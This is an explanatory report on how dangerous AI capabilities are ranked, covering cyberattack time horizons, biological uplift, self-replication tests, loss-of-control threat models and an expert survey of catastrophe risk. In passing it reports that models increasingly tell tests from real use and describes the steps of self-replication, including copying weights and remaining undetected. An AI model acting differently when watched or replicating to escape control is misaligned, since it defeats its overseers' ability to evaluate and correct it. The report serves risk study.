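# Ranking dangerous AI capabilities by growth rate, severity and tractability

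## What is being ranked, and who does the ranking?

General-purpose AI systems can do many kinds of work, such as writing text and code, searching the web and operating other software. People can use these abilities to do harm, and the systems can also do harm by malfunctioning. AI companies, governments, funders and researchers have limited staff and money to prevent this, so they have to decide which dangers to deal with first. A few publish their ranking, but more often it can only be inferred from what they test for, whom they hire and what they pay for.

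These rankings mostly cover dangerous capabilities. A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause or enable serious harm, whether or not it has done so. Several steps lie between such a capability and anyone getting hurt, and people who seem to disagree about a danger are often looking at different steps.

### From capability to harm

A capability is something a model can do, such as writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in a piece of software to break into the computer running it. This capability harms nobody by itself, and a hospital's own security staff may find it useful, since a working exploit is good proof that a flaw needs fixing. A threat model is a stated causal path from a capability, through an actor or a malfunction, to a particular harm. For example, a criminal gang gets access to the model, uses it to write an exploit for the server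 that holds a hospital's patient records, encrypts the records and demands a ransom. The hospital then cancels operations because its doctors cannot check patients' allergies.

Likelihood is the chance that the whole chain happens. It depends partly on the model and partly on outside factors, above all whether the hospital has patched the flaw. If it has, the exploit fails even though the model is just as capable. Harm is what patients and staff suffer if the whole chain happens, and it can change separately from likelihood. For example, keeping offline copies of its records doesn't make an unpatched hospital harder to break into, but it may let the hospital start working again within a day.

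The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, treats this kind of mapping as one of two prominent ways to identify AI risks. The other is the taxonomy, a list of risk categories with examples. A taxonomy is easier to write and compare, but it leaves out details such as the hospital's patch.

Before a release, a developer can test what a model does far more easily than it can predict what harm will follow. Companies therefore tie their promises to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Safeguards are measures that stop a capability from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring accounts for signs of an attack, or restricting access to vetted customers. For example, a company might promise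 that once a model can break into a well-defended network unaided, only approved security firms can use it.

Such a promise is only as reliable as the test behind it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and that scores shift with the wording of the prompt, which makes it hard to show that a model *cannot* do something. They also found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are even harder to protect because users can remove the safeguards more easily and the developer cannot recall the model.

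### The main dangers

The danger in the hospital example is a cyberattack. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little human oversight) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations.

The worry about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could guide a novice through work that used to require an expert. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule this out in testing. It is unclear how much the need for materials and laboratory skill still holds people back.

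AI research automation is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. It is on the list because it could speed up all the other dangers and leave less time to prepare for them, though it injures nobody directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

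Autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps without supervision. The worry is that it could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. By late 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had published an investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

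The last two dangers are psychological. Harmful manipulation is the use of an AI system to change people's beliefs or behaviour in ways that lead to serious harm. In experiments, AI-written text can change beliefs as effectively as human-written text, but in early 2026 there was still little evidence of manipulation at scale. Emotional harm to users arises mostly with companion chatbots, which tens of millions of people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some of these products may foster dependence or encourage dangerous acts, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. Some studies find that they reduce loneliness, while others find that they increase it. This harm can occur without an attacker, and perhaps without a very capable model.

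Some published rankings include risks that are not capabilities. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, describes a study in which researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland had experts rate 24 risks for the years 2025 to 2030. The five with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false or misleading information. Competitive dynamics are a condition under which companies and countries hurry and underinvest in safety, not something a model can do. Peter Slattery, one of the study's co-authors, calls them an instrumental risk that creates others. The "dangerous capabilities" category also overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks", since it includes help with building chemical or biological weapons. A danger's place on such a list therefore depends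 a good deal on how the researchers divide risks into categories.

### Why some abilities rise faster than others

AI progress is uneven, or "jagged" in the field's jargon. Systems that win gold medals at mathematics olympiads have failed to count the objects in a picture. Much of this unevenness comes from how developers train models after the first stage, in which a model learns patterns from a vast amount of text. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. What the model learns at this stage therefore depends heavily on where the score comes from.

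In code and mathematics, a program can do the scoring by running the model's code against a set of tests or comparing its final answer with the known one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a study of the statistics of these methods, writes the checker as a function *v*(*x*, *y*) that takes a question *x* and an answer *y* and returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The check takes little enough computation to repeat over an enormous number of attempts, and it is seldom mistaken. The main difficulty is that almost every attempt at a hard problem scores 0, so the model has to succeed by chance before training can reinforce the success.

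No program can check whether an essay is wise or whether a reply will comfort someone in grief. For such tasks, developers have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model on those preferences, and use its predictions as the score. People are slow and expensive, they disagree with one another, and the score estimates a quality that nobody observes directly.

This difference matters here because some of the dangers depend on coding. An attempted break-in either gains access or does not, and many AI research experiments produce a numerical result. Cyberattack and AI research automation therefore draw on the skills that are easiest to train. According to Burnham, Slattery puts coding and hacking among the fastest-growing areas. Weapons work is a mixed case, because a program can grade a virology exam but cannot check whether a procedure would work in the lab. Manipulation and emotional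 influence depend on how people respond, which takes time to find out.

This account is a little too simple, though. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained copies of one base model with different prompts and sources of reward. Scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 58.5 to between 78.0 and 84.2 under every arrangement. A copy trained on mathematics with automatic checking gained 24.4 points on HumanEval, despite seeing almost no programming prompts. A copy trained on chat, with rewards from a learned model, gained 23.8, so the improvement in code did not require an automatic checker. The training method mattered more for open-ended work than for code and mathematics. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, copies with nearly the same accuracy on checkable tasks scored anywhere from 29.9 to 61.2. The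 base model was weak by 2026 standards (it scored 7.7 on AIME, a hard school mathematics contest), so the pattern may not hold in full for the strongest systems.

A ranking also depends on which abilities have been measured. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) attributes the unevenness of AI abilities to mental functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, including social reasoning and emotional intelligence. Ordinary training data contain little information about these functions. The benchmarks used to test AI mostly miss them too, and favour abilities that models have already mastered. If that is right, a model's ability to exploit someone's loneliness could grow for some time without appearing in benchmark results.

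Tests of judgement do exist, and models do poorly on them but show some improvement. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included some. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended work, and report that expert reviewers unambiguously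 rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for one of their tests. These findings are compatible if models are improving at open-ended work, but more slowly than at checkable work.

### Who ranks, and what they hand out

Developers have the most direct control because they decide what to test a model for, which safeguards to build and whether to release it. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, documents that set out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. A typical framework names tracked categories, the kinds of capability the company commits to test for and guard against. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks differ in which risks they cover, where they set their thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

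Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, allocate staff and whatever access to models they can obtain. The UK institute also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK government commissioned, as the policy institute IISD notes. Such reports make no policy recommendations, but choosing which subjects to cover is a kind of ranking.

Philanthropic and public funders allocate grants. Some of this money goes to societal resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from AI-related shocks (the hospital's offline backups are a small example). Inside Privacy says this funding has increased, but that there are large gaps in the evidence about what it achieves.

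Researchers choose what to spend their careers on, and research groups choose what their teams work on. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) listed three lines of work for the autumn of 2025: the risk of losing control of advanced AI, the measurement of autonomy and AI research automation, and the automated monitoring of AI behaviour. Manipulation and emotional harm were not among them. A small organisation has to specialise, so their absence is not evidence that METR considers those harms unimportant, but together such choices form a field's priorities.

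These groups also depend on one another. AI companies give METR, a nonprofit, access to models, and METR assists government bodies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but outsiders could not check them against that evidence. The people most exposed to the harms have the least say. The experts in Burnham's account held developers and governments mainly responsible, and considered users and others affected by the systems the most vulnerable.

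### The change of emphasis, 2024 to 2026

Arguments about the ranking often use three quantities. Growth rate is how fast a measured ability improves, often given as a doubling time. Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, in deaths, money or damage to institutions. Tractability is how much of a problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve. People usually consider it together with neglectedness, which is how little effort the problem already receives.

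In 2024, a year of elections in many countries, misinformation was among the public's main worries about AI, and new models were commonly tested on general-knowledge exams. By 2026, leading models scored above 90% on undergraduate-level exams, which made it hard to distinguish them by their scores, and cyberattack, AI research automation and autonomy had become leading concerns. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered. They kept manipulation and companion chatbots, so the change was one of emphasis.

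People disagree about whether it was the right change. Its defenders argue that attention should go where ability is growing fastest and the worst outcomes are largest, because safeguards take time to build. Critics reply that growth looks fastest where tests are easiest to write, and that harms to beliefs and emotions are already happening. They can point out that the 272 experts still placed false information among their top five. Kapoor and colleagues take AI research automation seriously but want a broad range of defences centred on resilience, which they consider the most neglected. Much of the disagreement is about how often more capable models lead to more harm, and how often something like the hospital's patch prevents it.

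## How fast is each dangerous capability growing?

Growth rate is easier to quantify than severity or tractability, at least for hacking and software work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Tests of biological knowledge and self-replication use other units, so it takes some work to tell whether hacking ability is growing faster or is only easier to measure.

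### Measuring a time horizon

AISI's figure describes a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The method comes from METR and is described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Evaluators first pay professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. The model then attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

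Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to this decline. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes. The number α is higher for abler models, and β sets how quickly the odds of success fall each time the task gets twice as long. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. At 80% the left side is log 4, which gives a shorter horizon, 2 to the power (α − log 4)/β.

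A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The two hours are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than a person who already knows the code. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

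Evaluators estimate the doubling time with a second fit. They plot the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates and draw a straight line through the points. If the line rises by a quarter of a doubling each month, the doubling time is four months. A quantity that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*D* each year, which is 2.8 for eight months and 5.9 for 4.7 months.

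The estimated growth rate depends on the start date and the set of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old set had given 165 days for the period since 2023.

### Hacking

AISI has applied METR's method to short cybersecurity exercises in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

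The fall from eight months to 4.7 may partly come from the choice of period. The chart behind the slower estimate, in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, starts in early 2023. The faster estimate starts in late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. No single model accounts for the faster estimate, which stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

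Real attacks involve many such exercises in a row. AISI tests for this with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

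*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at 42.6 hours and $429. These times measure how long the model ran, so they cannot be compared with time horizons, which are measured in human hours. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

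The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and there was no security team watching, which might well have noticed an intruder who needed 15 hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is still strong evidence of fast growth, because eight months earlier the best model had only just managed to hack a network with weak defences.

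### Software and AI research

METR's November 2026 update estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured largely on software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, on a new and harder set with checkable answers. In March 2025, that length was about an hour.

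Some of these tasks resemble AI research, but they don't show how much faster research goes when a company uses the models. METR examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution to the research, though much of the evidence was open to several interpretations. The estimate is a ratio between two rates of progress, so it doesn't show how long any ability takes to double.

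METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from one model to the next on one well-defined task. A research programme also includes choosing what to try and waiting for experiments to run, so its overall gain could be much smaller.

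### From a doubling time to a date

People who set capability thresholds want to know when a model will reach them. If growth is steady, the waiting time is

*time to threshold* = *doubling time* × log₂(*threshold* / *current level*)

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the threshold is eight hours, a full working day, the length of task has to grow 30-fold, which is about 4.9 doublings (log₂ 30). At eight months per doubling, this would take 39 months, until about the end of 2028. At 4.7 months per doubling, it would take 23 months, until late summer 2027.

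Models were solving tasks of this length by the spring of 2026. AISI had six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and completed the sixth after AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process. These results came roughly eight months after Sonnet 4.5. For 4.9 doublings to fit in that time, each would have to take about 1.6 months.

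Most of the error comes from assuming that the old rate would continue, because a poor estimate of the starting level cannot explain a miss this large. If Sonnet 4.5's true horizon had been 64 minutes, four times the estimate, the formula would have needed only two fewer doublings and would still have given almost 14 months at the faster rate. Six tasks are a small sample, and a different six might have stayed unsolved for longer. But the models' near-perfect scores suggest that their 80% horizon on such tasks was above eight hours. AISI could not tell how far above, because its longest task was 12 hours. Anyone who had planned to have safeguards ready by the summer of 2027 would have been more than a year late.

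### Biology, chemistry and self-replication

For biology and chemistry, AISI compares models with people who hold PhDs. Its *Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, used two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. The experts scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, the best models scored about 23% in 2022 (40% below the experts), passed the experts in early 2024, and reached about 61% by 2025 (60% above them).

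This measure cannot keep doubling, because scores stop at 100%. A perfect score would be 163% above the experts' in biology and 108% above in chemistry. On questions about troubleshooting experiments, the best models already scored about 83%, almost 90% above the experts' 44%.

AISI also ran tests closer to laboratory work. People without a scientific background wrote plans for recovering a virus, some with help from a leading model and others with only the internet. The odds of a feasible plan were 4.7 times higher with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Models were less reliable at designing plasmids, rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences in online databases but often failed to join them in the right order. Specialists do this design task routinely, although models had outperformed experts at answering questions.

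Self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers, could contribute to loss of control. AISI tests parts of it separately, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing an identity check for a financial service. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model's success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in the summer of 2025. A doubling time is a poor measure of this growth because a success rate can't exceed 100%. The rise is about twelvefold, or 3.6 doublings in some 29 months, which is one every eight months, the same as AISI's first estimate for cyber, but another doubling would bring the success rate to 120%.

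An average over separate tests also overstates how close models are to full self-replication, which requires a model to obtain its own parameters, obtain computing power, copy itself there and remain undetected. If each step worked 60% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work only 13% of the time. In practice models were better at the early steps, such as obtaining computing power, than at copying themselves and persisting. AISI found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

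### From exams to agent tasks

A test is most informative when models get some of it right and some of it wrong. Models had mixed results on general-knowledge exams in 2023, but by 2026 the leading ones got almost everything right. The exams also cover only a small part of most threat models. For example, they don't test whether a system can try an exploit, read the error message and try something else, which a criminal would need it to do to break into a hospital's network.

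Evaluators therefore moved to agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps to reach a goal. These tasks would have been of little use in late 2023, when the best models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that take a person an hour or more. By mid-2025 the best models completed more than 40%, and evaluators could use the tasks to tell models apart.

Agent tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the most capable models. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to build, and OpenAI's models beat it the first time AISI tested them on it. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

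Harder tests take more work to develop, partly because someone has to time people doing them. Timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. In January 2026, METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. The measurements are therefore weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for assessing the newest models.

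### Comparing the rates

A doubling time is a fair measure of progress only if each doubling represents about the same improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale like Celsius, on which each degree is the same amount of warming. Nguyen and Fithian found a clear example in METR's data. For an AI model, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes is in the range where difficulty barely rises. If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, nearly one of the 4.9 doublings in the example above required little improvement, which would explain a little of the surprise.

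Estimates of the growth rate are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human timings and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR (2026) estimated in a March note that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to a set of unusual machine-learning problems, finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to AISI's. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, about four times the 3.6 hours that METR calculated with its enlarged set of tasks. Two domains can therefore grow at the same rate while one is years ahead, or appears to be because of how the human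 times were estimated.

The gap between two models can look very different from one test to another. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a test in which models attack real software and hardware. On that test, the success rate rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra on hard challenges, and from 14% to 63% on easy ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. If a test has only one difficulty level, progress looks sudden when models cross that level and doesn't show up at all when they don't.

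The results also depend on how much computing evaluators allow. AISI caps its short cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. On its ranges, AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably have kept improving beyond that. The cap makes models comparable over time, but capped results understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the models, especially newer ones, which benefit most from more tokens.

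Other features of the tests make models look more capable than they are. AISI's first two ranges were small and undefended, and the model started with access to the network. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, which much real work lacks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projected horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the projections 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. Part of this gap may come from the projection method, since Naam derives the horizons from a general index of benchmark scores. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap is real and horizons on real work grow at METR's latest rate, they lag behind the benchmarks by about 18 months. Naam's more serious objection is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's rate between June and October.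 If so, the lag is getting longer, and the benchmark's doubling time is the wrong one for predicting harm.

### Slow, or hard to measure?

The fast growth rates all come from work that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that harder-to-check tasks might not have sped up as much. Models may be improving faster on checkable work because developers can train them more easily when a program scores the results. Rapid improvement may also be easier to detect there, because the same program makes testing easier.

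There is some evidence that AI capabilities in other domains lag more in their current level than in their growth rate. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different time horizons. But AISI's examples of these fields are mathematics, competitive programming and operating a computer by sight, where it is usually clear whether an answer is right. They provide little evidence about persuasion, which researchers measure by how far people's opinions move, or about laboratory work.

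The better test is to give successive models the same open-ended task and have people judge the results. In METR's results on evaluation design, models went from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year. That shows progress, but two points on a rough scale are not enough to estimate a doubling time.

Biology is the hardest capability to rank by growth rate. Models are nearing the maximum score on its question sets, and laboratory trials are slow because cells and viruses take time to grow. The lack of a doubling time for weapons-related skill is therefore almost no evidence of how fast it is growing. AISI's early results with novices suggest that practical ability is rising too. People with no laboratory experience could succeed at difficult procedures when they had a model to consult, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed.

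## How severe and how likely are the harms?

Priorities depend on severity and likelihood as well as growth, because a fast-growing capability can do little damage while a slower one makes a terrible event possible. Severity and likelihood are harder to measure than a time horizon because the worst harms on the list have never happened, so most estimates come from experts.

### Expected harm and risk matrices

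The usual way to combine severity and likelihood is to calculate expected harm. An analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the loss in each by its probability, and adds up the results:

*expected harm* = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *pₙLₙ*

Suppose a group of hospitals thinks that a ransomware attack has an 8% chance of costing it $10 million next year and a 1% chance of costing it $500 million. The expected loss is $0.8 million plus $5 million, or $5.8 million, and most of it comes from the less likely outcome. If the chance of the $500 million loss should be 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss rises by $5 million, but doubling the chance of the $10 million loss to 16% adds only $0.8 million.

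Many organisations don't have such numbers and instead use a risk matrix, a coloured grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Suppose the hospitals count a likelihood below 10% as low, a likelihood of 10% to 50% as medium, and a loss of $1 million to $100 million as medium. Their matrix is green where a low likelihood meets a medium loss, and amber where both are medium. Staff enter the ransomware attack by its more typical outcome, a $10 million loss, so it is rated green. A leak of patient records, with a 12% chance of costing $1.2 million, is rated amber. The hospitals would deal with the leak first, although its expected loss is $144,000, a fortieth of the attack's.

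The matrix goes wrong here because it puts 9% and 12% in different bands but $1.2 million and $10 million in the same one. It also gives each risk only one cell, which leaves out the $500 million outcome. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described such faults in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and showed that when rarer harms are also worse, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random. Many AI risks follow this pattern. Bad advice from a chatbot is common and usually does little harm, whereas an engineered pandemic would be rare and do enormous harm.

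### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the study of 272 experts that Burnham described, avoids the single cell. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts came from 37 countries, and each had worked on AI risk for at least two years or had made three substantial research contributions. They answered from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

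The 24 risks come from an MIT taxonomy that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They range from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. The researchers defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, two of which are shown here.

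| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

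The other eight are damage to infrastructure, property and the environment; toxic content; discrimination; and harm to rights, democratic norms and privacy. According to MIT FutureTech, experts had to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep doing what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the results for the five risks with the highest mean severity. The last figure for false information comes from PPC Land, a trade news site.

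| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
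| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% |

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

### How the statistic changes the ranking

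False information has almost the same mean severity as dangerous capabilities but a far lower chance of catastrophe. The two statistics differ because the severity levels are not evenly spaced. Up to level 4, each step means a roughly hundredfold larger financial loss, and the step to level 5 is bigger still. The researchers calculate mean severity by multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding up the results, so it does not measure expected harm.

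Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard that advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. Mean severity does not do this in dollars or deaths, because it gives far too little weight to the top level. Suppose one expert puts 50 points on "substantial" and 50 on "severe", and another puts 5, 15, 25, 35 and 20 points on the five levels, from lowest to highest. Both have a mean severity of 3.5. If typical losses at the top three levels are $10 million, $1 billion and $1 trillion, the first expert's answer implies an expected loss of about $500 million and the second's about $200 billion, or 400 times as much.

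The chance of catastrophe is a better guide to expected harm if different kinds of catastrophe are about equally large. By this measure, dangerous capabilities are 1.7 times as serious as false information, and the top five change. Environmental harm (17%, according to PPC Land) and AI that pursues its own goals (about 17%) both move ahead of competitive dynamics. False information comes eighth at best. The *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, sorts risks by chance of catastrophe by default, while the paper's main list uses mean severity.

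News coverage has confused severity with likelihood. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the five risks with the highest mean severity as the ones most likely to be catastrophic. It also reported a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", but the definition of catastrophe behind that figure also includes a $100 billion loss with no deaths.

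Only 0.05 points of mean severity separate first place from fifth, so these gaps shouldn't carry much weight either. Part of any gap may also come from who answered, since different people rated different risks. Some 120 experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, 71 in false information and 34 in environmental harm.

### Disinformation and top concerns

"False information" in this study means errors that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently. Deliberate campaigns belong to a separate item, "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", so the 12.8% does not reflect what experts think of influence operations.

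In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most for the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and "loss of consensus reality", in which personalised AI-generated misinformation undermines people's shared sense of the facts, came next with 21.6% each.

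Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been swayed by prominent risks outside their own fields or cared about things the severity scale doesn't measure. The second explanation is plausible here because none of the scale's ten kinds of harm is psychological, so a chatbot that made millions of people lonelier would score low unless it also led to deaths or financial losses.

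### What counts as a catastrophe

The study's definition of catastrophe is lenient and groups very different harms together. A million deaths and a $100 billion loss both reach the top level, which equates one death with a $100,000 loss. "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" is at the same level, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that its severity may be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million.

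The financial threshold may also be easy to reach. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because existing estimates put some current damage above $10 billion a year. If losses add up over five years, the new threshold is only $20 billion a year. At least one expert read it this way, writing that scams in Australia alone already cost about $10 billion a year. The expert doubted that anyone could keep the worldwide cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years. On this reading, many ordinary frauds could add up to a catastrophe. The categories also overlap, since the expert cited scams when discussing misinformation, but fraud is a separate item on the list.

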